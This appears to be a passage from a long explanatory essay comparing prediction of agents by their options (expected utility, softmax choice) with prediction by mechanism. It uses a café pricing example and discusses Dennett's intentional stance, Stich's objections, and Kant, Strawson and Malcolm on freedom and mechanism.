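# Predicting other agents by their options or by their mechanism, and what each method assumes about agency

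## Two ways to predict what another agent will do

Predicting what another agent will do is a problem in economics, game theory, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. An agent, in the loosest sense, is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. One method, prediction by options, is to list what the agent could do, work out which option would best serve its goals given its beliefs, and expect it to take that option or one nearly as good. The other, prediction by mechanism, is to find what produces the behaviour (the parts, the program, or a rule that has fitted the behaviour so far) and use that to work out what the agent will do next, without referring to goals.

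Both methods often apply to the same object. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalizes the contrast. Its simplest example, the thermostat, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat can be described as a device that heats whenever the room is colder than the setting, or as an agent whose goal is to keep the room near the setting. The two descriptions are about equally short, and either works. For AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the go-playing program that picks a move directly from the position, the mechanical description is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the goal of winning at go can be stated in a line.

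Predicting by options seems to assume more than predicting by mechanism. Talk of options and goals suggests an agent in more than the loose sense, perhaps even one that is free to do otherwise. Whether the method needs these assumptions depends on its inputs.

### What goes into prediction by options

A bakery has just cut the price of its coffee by 10 percent, and the baker wants to know whether the café next door will follow. She lists the café's two options, matching the cut or holding its price, and assumes that the café's owner wants profit. She also needs to know what the owner believes each option would bring. In this example, the owner expects £60 a day from matching. The owner expects holding to bring £30 a day if the bakery keeps its new price and £60 if it goes back to the old one, and thinks the two equally likely.

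The standard way to put such beliefs and goals together is expected utility, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an option, s is a way the world might turn out, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and U(a, s) is how much the agent values the result of doing a in s. Holding has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60, or £45. The probabilities have to be the owner's. If the baker has privately decided to end her discount on Friday, holding is in fact worth about as much to the café as matching, but the owner doesn't know this, so a prediction based on the baker's knowledge would go wrong.

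To predict an action from an agent's options, beliefs and goals, a predictor also needs a choice rule, which leads from the values of the options to an action. Expected utility theory has the simplest one. Its slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The entry treats this as a theory of how people should decide, but notes that classical economics often uses it as a theory of how they do decide, which is the use a predictor needs. Under this rule, the baker should be certain that the café will match.

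Certainty is too much to ask of café owners. The usual repair is a rule that gives every option some probability and gives better options more of it, the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

The sum runs over all the options b, and U now stands for each option's expected value. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these values. Matching is worth £15 more than holding, so with β at 0.2 per pound, the café is exp(0.2 × 15) = exp(3) ≈ 20 times as likely to match as to hold. The probability of matching is about 20/21, or 0.95.

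The number β sets how closely choice follows value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), choice is completely random when β is zero and always optimal when β is infinite. At 0.05 per pound the café would match with probability 0.68, and at 1 per pound it would hold about once in three million times. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), the agent starts with a prior leaning towards some actions. It follows only that leaning when β is zero, and β can also be negative, with the agent always picking the worst option at minus infinity.

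*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls β the rationality parameter, but a value of β indicates little about how rational an agent is unless the scale of the utilities is also known. This is because β is expressed per unit of utility, so its value changes with that scale, just as 0.2 per pound is 0.002 per penny. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it −1, the fitted β is log 2, about 0.69. Doubling both utilities halves the fitted β, although the mouse behaves exactly as before.

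The randomness also doesn't have to be a failing in the agent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points to a rival family, random-utility models, in which the agent always maximises but the values it maximises shift at random. If a café matches 19 times in 20, the baker's forecast is the same whether the owner makes a mistake once in 20 times or makes none and has reasons that vary in ways the baker cannot see.

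Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an argument for using an exponential rather than another increasing function, which goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose that the odds between any two options depend only on the difference in their values, not on the other options available. With three options, the odds of the first against the second, times the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third. The differences in value add while the odds multiply, so the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products. Among increasing functions, only exponentials do this. If the café could also undercut the bakery, for £50 a day, the probability of matching would drop to 0.84, but matching would still be 20 times as likely as holding.

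The condition about the rest of the list fails, as Pitis notes, when options are similar or correlated, and the rule then breaks down. The list of options is part of the baker's model, and she can get it wrong. If she enters "match on the printed menu" and "match on the chalkboard" as separate options, each worth £60, her forecast of a match rises from 0.95 to 0.98, although nothing in the café has changed. If matching and holding were worth the same, the double entry would move the forecast from one half to two thirds.

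In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) build planning programs that model other agents, including what those agents believe about each other. Their fuller description of an agent includes its beliefs, actions and rewards, what it can observe, how its actions change the world, how its observations depend on the state of the world, and how it adds up rewards over time. The last item matters because two cafés with the same options and daily takings will act differently if only one is willing to lose money until Christmas to drive the bakery out.

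### What goes into prediction by mechanism

Suppose now that software sets the café's prices and matches every competitor's cut above 5 percent. A baker who knows this can predict that the café will match the 10 percent cut without considering what the owner wants.

She might know it in two quite different ways. A former employee may have shown her the software's settings, in which case she knows its inner parts. Or she may have kept a record of past cuts and noticed that the café ignored the small ones and followed the large ones. That gives her a rule fitted to the café's behaviour, which she can use without knowing that there is any software.

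*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys many ways of fitting such rules. The oldest, "fictitious play", uses the past frequency of each action as its probability. If the café followed 12 of the baker's 20 earlier cuts, the forecast probability that it will follow the next one is 0.6. If all 12 were above 5 percent and the other 8 below, splitting the record by the size of the cut gives much better forecasts. But the baker has to think of splitting by size, and not by weekday or weather. Forecasts are unreliable if the baker omits the factor that matters, and including too many factors leaves too few past cuts to support each forecast. Conditioning on the last five cuts, each sorted into one of four size bands, requires up to 4⁵ = 1,024 separate forecasts.

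Researchers get around this in several ways. They can fit a small machine with a limited number of internal states, or look up the most similar past case. They can also start with a list of ready-made behaviours ("never matches", "matches above 5 percent", "always matches") and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. This last method is quick if the list includes the true behaviour or something close to it. Otherwise, the forecasts can be wrong, and researchers can't detect the error from the probabilities.

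Reading a pricing program's settings and fitting a rule to its past prices can both lead to the conclusion that "it matches cuts above 5 percent", but the two methods can support different predictions beyond that. The settings may include an instruction to stop matching once the price falls below the cost of the ingredients, which the price record won't show if no cut has ever gone that deep. The record, however, reflects everything that has affected the price, including things missing from the settings, such as an owner who switches the software off on Sundays.

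Prediction by options can also draw on past behaviour. Albrecht and Stone also cover methods that use an agent's past actions to estimate its utility function, then predict that it will do whatever maximises that function. The two ways of predicting differ in whether the model ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, which is the distinction Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi draw between "intentional" and "subintentional" models. Fictitious play and machines with a fixed set of states are both subintentional.

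### When the café's costs rise

The two methods agree so far, but their forecasts differ once wages rise. Matching brings in more customers and needs a second barista, so it now yields only £40 a day, while holding needs no extra staff and still yields £45. The softmax odds of matching against holding become exp(0.2 × −5) = exp(−1), or 0.37 to 1, and the probability of a match drops to 0.27. The rule in the software has no input for wages, so the forecast based on it doesn't change. The table gives the probability that the café matches a 10 percent cut. It also includes ε-greedy, a choice rule used by Orseau and colleagues, in which the agent takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes another. Here ε is 0.05.

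| How the baker predicts | Before (match £60, hold £45) | After (match £40, hold £45) |
|---|---|---|
| Options, highest expected utility | 1 | 0 |
| Options, ε-greedy | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Options, softmax | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Mechanism, the software's rule | 1 | 1 |

The choice rule matters a good deal. Softmax and ε-greedy give the same figure before the change but very different figures after it, because ε-greedy does not account for how small the £5 difference is.

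Which method is right depends on whether anyone has looked at the software since wages went up. If nobody has, the café matches, as the mechanism forecast predicts. The option forecast correctly calculated that the owner would rather hold, but the software sets the price. If the owner has reviewed the software, she has seen that its rule now earns her £5 a day less than holding would, and she has most likely removed it, in which case the café holds. A baker who relies on the old settings is then wrong until she sees the new ones, and one who relies on the café's past record is wrong until enough new cases outweigh the old.

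*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides terms for the difference. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation it may observe. A change in the world can alter the policy if it happens before the agent settles the policy and the agent knows of it, but a later change cannot, even if the policy no longer makes sense. Wages rose after the café set its policy, so the rise can affect the policy only if a review reopens it. In the paper's own example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. The paper therefore counts the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

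Much of the baker's problem, then, is deciding whether she is predicting the software alone or the software and its owner. If she thinks a review is as likely as not to have taken place, she can average the two models' predictions, which gives a match a probability of about 0.63 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.27).

### Four meanings of "assuming agency"

The baker who reasons by options seems to assume that the café is an agent, while the baker who reads the settings doesn't seem to. "Assuming that the café is an agent" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true of a baker without the others.

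It can mean that the café does, at least roughly, what makes sense given its beliefs and goals. This is the rationality assumption. Albrecht and Stone use "rationality" to mean that the other agent maximises some utility function. A softmax rule with positive β is a weaker form of the assumption, because it gives good options more probability than bad ones but not all of it.

It can also mean that the café is responsive, so that it would act differently if it learned that its actions had different consequences. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this property. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

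The café's first software is like the rock. While matching paid £60, its output was what a rational owner would have wanted, but it would have produced the same output if matching had paid nothing. Conversely, an owner with a strongly negative β, who reliably picks the worse option, fails the rationality assumption badly but is still responsive, because she switches her choice as soon as the options' values swap.

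The first software does respond in one sense, since the café's price moves when the bakery cuts its own. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that disputes over whether this is adaptation have no answer until someone specifies which changes in behaviour count. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does. Kenton and colleagues' definition of responsiveness settles the café's case, because it requires behaviour to change in response to information about consequences, and the first software takes in no such information.

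A third meaning of autonomy concerns the predictor as much as the café. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's autonomy assumption consists of two postulates, that no agent can directly change the model that describes another and that no agent can directly observe it. The baker can influence the café only through things it can notice, such as her own price, and can learn about it only from what it does. A former employee with the password breaks the assumption, even if the café makes its decisions in the same way as before.

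The last meaning is that the café has open options, which means more than one course of action is possible for it when it chooses. This meaning is the closest to free will and the one people most readily associate with the word "options".

The first three assumptions can all hold for a deterministic system. Suppose the owner replaces the 5 percent rule with a program that reads the wage bill and the bakery's price every morning, calculates the day's profit from matching and from holding, and posts whichever price earns more. Given the same figures, it always posts the same price. It satisfies the rationality assumption because it chooses the best action for its goal, given its estimates. It is responsive because it switches from matching to holding when the wage bill rises and the profit from matching falls to £40. The autonomy assumption also holds as long as the baker can neither see nor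 edit the program. The formal theory allows this, since Kenton and colleagues define even a decision rule that looks random as a deterministic function of the agent's information and an outside source of noise.

It is harder to say whether this program has open options. Once the morning's figures are in, only one price can come out, so in one sense holding was never open on a day when matching paid £60. But List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, separates what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. Even if the complete physical state of a deterministic world allows only one future, a coarser description of the agent and its surroundings may allow several. For example, "a café whose neighbour has just cut its price by 10 percent" could describe a café that matches the cut or one that holds its price. The baker's list of options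 describes the café at this coarser level. This leaves open whether her forecast requires the café to have those options in any sense, or only requires her to use the list.

Asking whether prediction by options presupposes agency therefore means asking which of the four assumptions it needs, and the same question applies to prediction by mechanism. Prediction by mechanism can do without the rationality assumption, but it still requires others. The baker who reads the settings needs the autonomy assumption to be false, at least the half that says she cannot look inside. The baker who works from the record doesn't have to assume anything about autonomy, but she has to suppose either that the café is not responsive or that nothing it would respond to has changed.

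## The view that prediction by options assumes only rationality

Dennett argues that predicting an agent by its options requires assuming only that the agent is rational. He developed this view over about twenty years, and his usual example is a chess-playing computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances that the computer's opponent could take to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would determine the state of every component and use the laws of physics to trace the effect of her move through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but the number of variables would overwhelm anyone. From the design stance, she would ignore the physics and use the program, if she knows it, to work out the reply to any move. She would be right unless the machine broke down. From the intentional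 stance, she would work out which reply is a good one, given the information the computer has about the position, and expect that reply.

Each stance takes less work than the one before but adds an assumption that may be false. The physical stance relies only on the laws of nature. The design stance also assumes that the machine is working properly, and the intentional stance further assumes that its program is sensible. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrates this trade-off with an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance is useful for predicting what it will do.

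The physical and design stances are both forms of prediction by mechanism, although the design stance also involves an assumption about what the maker wanted. A person who uses the clock's dial to predict when it will ring doesn't attribute any goals to the clock, but she does assume that its maker wanted it to ring on time.

The intentional stance seldom predicts a player's exact move. According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), it usually eliminates only about ninety percent of the legal moves, so if there are 40, the opponent still has four to consider. Its predictions about people are similarly coarse. It can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but it may predict with confidence that he won't buy utilities today.

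Because the forecasts leave out so much detail, each can be used to make the next. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Anyone could predict that the President would meet the Cabinet and dismiss him, that reporters would write stories about it, and that newspaper readers would write letters about the editorials on those stories. Dennett points out that no practical extension of physics or biology could predict the letters from the announcement.

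### Where the beliefs and desires come from

To predict what the café would do, the baker had to know what its owner believed and wanted. Dennett's strategy is to infer both from what the owner ought to believe and want, given her situation.

The rule for beliefs is to credit a system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. We therefore credit the café's owner with knowing her own costs and the bakery's new price, but not the baker's private plans. We also don't credit her with knowing the ratio of spectacles to trousers among her customers, because she could count them but has no use for the answer. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually appeals to true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because Jones told him so, and because he rightly believes that Jones is clever and had no wish to deceive him. Dennett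 guesses that the rule covers at least nine in ten of anyone's beliefs.

For desires, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others, then adds whatever the system believes to be a good means to these. Odd or harmful desires need a separate explanation. The predictor can usually attribute very specific desires only if the system has stated them. Nobody would think a stranger wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy unless he had asked for them. Finally, the predictor works out what a rational agent with these beliefs and desires would do.

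A predictor can thus assume that a system is rational in what it believes, what it wants and how it chooses. The basic rationality assumption covers only the choice. A baker who has asked the café's owner about her beliefs and plans needs only this basic assumption to predict what she will do. A baker who has never met her must also assume that her beliefs and desires are rational. Some objections to Dennett count against the rules for beliefs and desires but not against the rule for choice.

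### From the thermostat to the true believer

The strategy seems to work on too many things. Dennett applies it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. The strategy also seems to work on a lectern, if we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is correct but worthless, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

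The thermostat is a slightly better case, because we can predict from its supposed goal when it will switch the boiler off. But it has no concept of a room or of heat. With a different sensor and output, the same device would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most it can "believe" is that something is too high or too low.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can see people shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, and so the number of ways to interpret its internal states. Eventually practically only one interpretation is left, in which the states are about the heat in this room. The simple thermostat is a limiting case because it is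 at the bottom of this scale. People are at the top, and Dennett finds no "magic moment" in between at which real belief begins.

On this view, a true believer is any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or how the system works inside. In another of Dennett's examples, two robots, Ruth and Sally, copy a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally runs on a quite different program that gives the same responses, apart from delays and slips. Someone who attributes Mary's beliefs to either robot will predict its actions equally well. The definition does restrict a system's inner workings indirectly, since nothing as simple as a thermostat could behave as Mary does. Dennett also expects some version of the theory that brains store beliefs in an inner language to turn out to be right,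 but he regards this as a separate hypothesis, and the predictions don't depend on it.

*Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) objects that Dennett's account of how we attribute rationality is circular. His definition of a believer is circular in a related way, because he describes the intentional strategy in terms of belief and desire and then explains belief as what the strategy successfully attributes. This would be a serious fault in a definition meant for someone who didn't know what a belief was, but it matters much less to a predictor, who can follow the strategy's steps and check whether the forecasts come true.

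### What a Martian physicist would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if being a believer depends on whether the strategy is useful, it may depend on who is using it. He imagined Martians so clever that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a swarm of particles and can calculate days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without having to think of anyone as wanting to sell. People would then be believers to one another but only mechanisms to the Martians.

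Dennett replies that these Martians would overlook something that exists regardless of who is looking. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But any number of other movements, by him or by another broker, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian could predict each of these movements without noticing what they have in common.

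Dennett adds a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They are watching when the telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. Her side of the conversation makes clear that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate a vast number of events to get there, including how the car slows down and avoids a collision at an intersection five miles away that the Earthling knows nothing about.

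The argument from the contest is roughly that the Earthling forecasts correctly with a tiny fraction of the Martian's information, and luck can't explain his success because people make forecasts like his all day and are mostly right. His forecast must therefore rest on some regularity in the world, which he found by thinking about what Mr Gardner believes and wants. The Martian's calculations contain every instance of this regularity, but he has never identified it, so the Earthling's success looks to him like magic.

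A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in his calculations, and then the forecast wouldn't surprise him. Dennett agrees that the Martian could predict the forecast word for word, but thinks the Martian would still be baffled by how a lump of matter with no access to the events on the road could produce a true sentence about the car.

The same puzzle can arise with a rock. Someone glances at a rugged slope, sees nothing a rock could get stuck on, and predicts that a rock released at the top will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, one moment at a time, makes the same prediction by working out every bounce. The person knew nothing about the bounces, so their success should also look like magic to the Martian. But the rock has no mind, and nobody needs to assume it has one to make the prediction.

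This shows that the contest doesn't prove that people have beliefs. A shortcut that works on little information is evidence of a regularity, but rocks on slopes also behave regularly, and they have no beliefs. This doesn't refute Dennett's claim that the Martian has overlooked something real. But to infer beliefs from a real regularity, he also needs the claim, which he makes only briefly, that the patterns in human behaviour can be described only from the intentional stance.

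The rock and Mr Gardner do seem to differ on this point. A physicist can explain why the shortcut works for the rock in terms of height, energy and obstacles, without tracing each bounce. No similar explanation covers the wine. Mrs Gardner could have sent a telegram, or left a message in French with a colleague who translates it, and the bottle would still have arrived. Adding "don't" before "pick up" would have barely changed the sound of her call, but the dinner would have had no wine. The successful messages have their meaning in common. Unlike a rock stopped by a fence, Mr Gardner can also find another way home if the road is closed.

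Dennett later gave an example of this kind, a restaurant with a sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changes in what passers-by take it to mean predict the size of the crowd better than changes in its colour or lettering. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they bring together otherwise disparate episodes, a general condition that fits these cases. Telegrams and telephone calls meet the condition, but rolling rocks don't, because their descents already have a physical explanation in common. The condition also excludes thermostats, to which Dennett does apply intentional concepts.

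With this condition added, the argument no longer fails for the rock. But it still doesn't show that no other vocabulary could ever serve the same purpose. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a better one. Dennett accepts that this could happen, but he calls Churchland's expectation a hunch and offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet on it.

### When a pattern is real

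*Real Patterns* uses a measurement in place of the Martians. Dennett starts with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, and random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule "ten black, ten white" and a list of the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

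Information theory gives the size of the saving. If the noise flips each dot with probability p, then the shortest list of exceptions takes on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With one dot in a hundred flipped, the list of exceptions takes about 73 bits, and the rule adds only a few more. With a quarter of them flipped, the list takes about 730. With half of them flipped, it takes the full 900, so the rule saves nothing, and by this test the bars are no longer there. Most predictors accept an error rate instead of listing exceptions, as the baker does when she gives the café a 5 percent chance of holding its price.

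Dennett then applies the test to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised. Its world is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the world's entire physics, and nothing in it is random or hidden. Even so, one can build a computer out of these cells, on a grid of about 10¹³, and have it play chess against itself.

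An observer who wants to know the program's next move can apply the rule to a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, about 10¹⁸ steps in all. Or she can work out in her head which move is best for White. The second method can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine mid-game. But it takes so much less computation that the pattern counts as real despite these errors.

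The test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones both predict what a woman called Ella will do, using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Both do far better than chance. They sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself, and each treats his own mistakes as noise. If neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his account, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles which account describes what Ella really believes.

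Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter test: a physical system has a pattern, in the fullest sense, only if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This excludes some absurd cases, such as reading a game of chess into the ripples on a pond, because the translation would need a long codebook that itself contained the whole game.

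### The lemonade seller

People often make mistakes in reasoning, and an account that starts from rationality has to accommodate them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), an essay the philosopher Stephen Stich first wrote in the early 1980s, argues that Dennett's account can't. Stich's example is a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. If the boy were ideally rational, he would have to believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents or be trying to cheat his customer out of 2 cents. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet.

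The difficulty is general, because an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who failed to halt an operation that ended in an explosion. The data on Oscar's desk logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody knew that the data implied it until a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months later. In ordinary language, we can easily say that Oscar believed the data but not the equation. An ideally rational system can't be in that position. Stich adds that the psychological study of errors in reasoning would become incoherent if psychologists used "belief" in the ideal sense.

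He also gives cases about desires. One man buys and eats a chocolate bar, though he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. Another dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. These cases are hard to square with the rule that a system wants what it ought to want, but they don't challenge the choice rule. Anyone who knows how badly the collector wants the spider can predict the trip to Nevada by assuming that he acts sensibly on that desire. The lemonade seller is a harder case for the choice rule, because he may want what he should and know the value of every coin, yet still get the change wrong.

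Dennett sometimes supports the ideal by arguing that evolution designed people to believe what they ought to believe. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something, and then treats every similar food as poisonous, will have many false beliefs but a better chance of survival.

Dennett's main reply is that perfect rationality is only a starting point, which the predictor in *True Believers* revises downwards as circumstances require. In an earlier passage that Stich quotes, he conceded that people correct their forecasts with generalisations from experience, but insisted that all such lore rests on a "fundamental generative and normative framework". He also argues that when a confused person seems to believe a contradiction, there may be no fact about exactly what that person believes, just as there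 is no correct wiring diagram for an amplifier that has partly melted.

The boy's likely reaction to being corrected at the lemonade stand counts in Dennett's favour. If the customer points out the mistake, the boy will probably look surprised, apologise and hand over 2 cents. The customer can predict this because he assumes the boy believes he gave the right change and wants to be honest. The arithmetic mistake is a small exception to a pattern that otherwise holds.

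Stich considers a version of this reply and still prefers to drop the ideal. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves. We can easily describe someone who is bad at sums because we make such mistakes too. He contrasts Oscar with Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto has memorised the instruction, is paying attention and sees the light, but says it never occurred to him to give the order. Nobody would accept this, and most people would look for a hidden motive. By the standard of perfect rationality, Oscar and Otto have both failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew. Stich's account explains why only Otto's failure is baffling, and in this respect it describes better than Dennett's how people predict one another.

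Imagining oneself in the other's place is less help with a chess computer, whose mistakes need not resemble ours. A player who can work out the computer's best move will predict it better that way than by asking what she would do in its place. But chess suits Dennett's approach unusually well, because the rules fix the goal and all the information is on the board. In Stich's example of a frog when an insect flies past, no theory of rationality determines whether the frog ought to believe that there is an insect, that there is food, or only that a flick of the tongue will bring something tasty.

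A predictor can draw on both by starting with a goal-seeking model and adding the errors people are known to make. The softmax rule does this only crudely. It predicts that the boy will sometimes give the wrong change and that large errors will be rarer than small ones, but it cannot predict that he will do worse on hard sums than on easy ones.

### Which assumptions remain

On Dennett's terms, then, the intentional stance needs the rationality assumption in a rough form, but not the autonomy assumption. An engineer who can read and edit the chess program may still predict it by looking for the best move, because that is quicker. The stance also works in the Game of Life, where every cell is visible. It doesn't need open options in any sense that conflicts with determinism, either. The chess player in the grid has only one possible future, but a list of its legal moves is still useful for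 predicting it. Dennett treats separately whether such a player could be responsible for its moves.

A single forecast can succeed without responsiveness, as when the baker assumed that the café wanted profit and the software matched her price cut by a fixed rule. But someone using the strategy revises the beliefs they attribute to a system whenever its experience changes, and revises the forecast accordingly. Their forecasts can stay right through many such changes only if the system's behaviour changes too. Dennett doesn't assume responsiveness at the outset, but anything that meets his standard for a true believer will have a good deal of it.

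The café's software also shows how a useful attribution can be false. As long as matching paid £60, "it wants profit" and "it matches cuts above 5 percent" both gave the right forecast. After wages rose, only the second did. In 1971 Dennett was content to say that the calculation is the same whether we call what we attribute to a chess computer beliefs or something else. By 1981 he had a standard for when such attributions are true. A system believes something if the best (most predictive) interpretation of it includes that belief. An attribution that works only for a while, or only for people who don't know any better, can fail this standard. But for Dennett the best interpretation as a whole can't be false, because there is no further fact about the system that could make it false.

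Stich thinks that an agent can be predictable from the intentional stance and still have no beliefs. He takes beliefs to be internal states that cause behaviour, so if brains turned out to contain no such states, nobody would ever have believed anything, however good the predictions had been. He can also draw on an awkward concession by Dennett, who granted that discovering some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our view of them as believers. Yet the puppets would be exactly as predictable from the intentional stance after the discovery as before it.

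Dennett could answer that the beliefs are real but belong to the Martians, much as the wish for profit belonged to the café's owner and not to her software. But that answer depends on what produces the behaviour, which his definition of a believer was meant to make unnecessary to consider. The difference matters to a predictor if the signal from Mars fails, because a forecast based on the puppet's own beliefs and desires will then be wrong.

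## The view that prediction by options assumes free choice

Dennett's concession about the Martian puppets can support a much stronger claim than his own. If people would stop seeing the puppets as believers once they learned what was moving them, then perhaps anyone who explains a person by beliefs and goals already assumes that nothing similar is moving that person. On this view, the baker who predicts what the café will do from its options treats its owner as free, and would have to stop if she came to see the owner as a mechanism.

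### Kant and Strawson on two standpoints

The classic argument linking reason to freedom comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he argues that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom", meaning that it must regard itself as free whenever it acts. He reasons that if someone thought an outside impulse had settled her judgement, she would no longer regard it as the work of her own reason. The café's owner, for example, can't work out whether to match a price cut while treating her conclusion as something that will happen to her.

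Kant says that we must ascribe this idea of freedom to every rational being with a will, so the baker must ascribe it to the café's owner. But this commits the baker only to the view that the owner takes herself to be free. Kant explains in a footnote that he starts from the idea of freedom to avoid having to prove that anyone is free in fact. He needs only the idea to argue that moral laws bind any being that can't help acting as if it were free.

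He also holds that a person can consider herself from two standpoints. As a member of what he calls the intelligible world, she is subject to laws that come from reason alone. As part of the world that the senses reveal, she is subject to the laws of nature. Kant counts desires and preferences as part of nature. When the baker predicts that the café will match because its owner wants profit, she is relying on what Kant regards as natural causes, not on the owner's freedom. His view might matter more to a forecast that the owner will do something because it is right, such as returning an overpayment that nobody else has noticed.

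The philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), contrasts two attitudes we can take towards other people. In the participant attitude, we are involved with them and can feel resentment, gratitude or forgiveness towards them. In the objective attitude, we see a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Someone whose attitude is wholly objective can fight or negotiate with the other person, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

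Strawson's participant and objective attitudes don't correspond to prediction by options and prediction by mechanism, because we can predict by options while taking the objective attitude. A negotiator has to predict which offers the other side will accept, and usually does so by considering what the other side wants, yet Strawson allows negotiation within the objective attitude. He also says that we sometimes take this attitude to normal adults as an aid to policy. The baker could do the same when she sets her prices, thinking about the owner's goals without resenting her.

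Strawson also holds that the participant attitude doesn't depend on rejecting determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. We take the objective attitude to people with severe delusions because they can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because we think causes determine only their behaviour. Strawson doubts that human beings could keep up the objective attitude towards everyone, even if they were convinced of determinism. So a baker could be a determinist even if she had to adopt the participant attitude to make her forecast.

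### Malcolm's man on the ladder

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968) gives a reason to think that the two methods can't both be right about the same person. He imagines a finished neuroscience that explains and predicts every movement of the human body, except those caused by outside pushes and pulls. Under its laws, which make no reference to purposes, an organism of a certain structure will make a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state. Malcolm calls the view that such a theory is true of us "mechanism".

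Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof and he wants it back. This explanation relies on the principle that someone who has a goal, and believes an action is necessary for it, will take the action if nothing interferes. Malcolm argues that no experiment could refute this principle. Suppose the man has a ladder, isn't afraid of heights and has no other reason to stay on the ground, but doesn't climb. We would conclude that he didn't really want his hat. Neuroscience could therefore show at most that the principle never applies, because nobody has goals.

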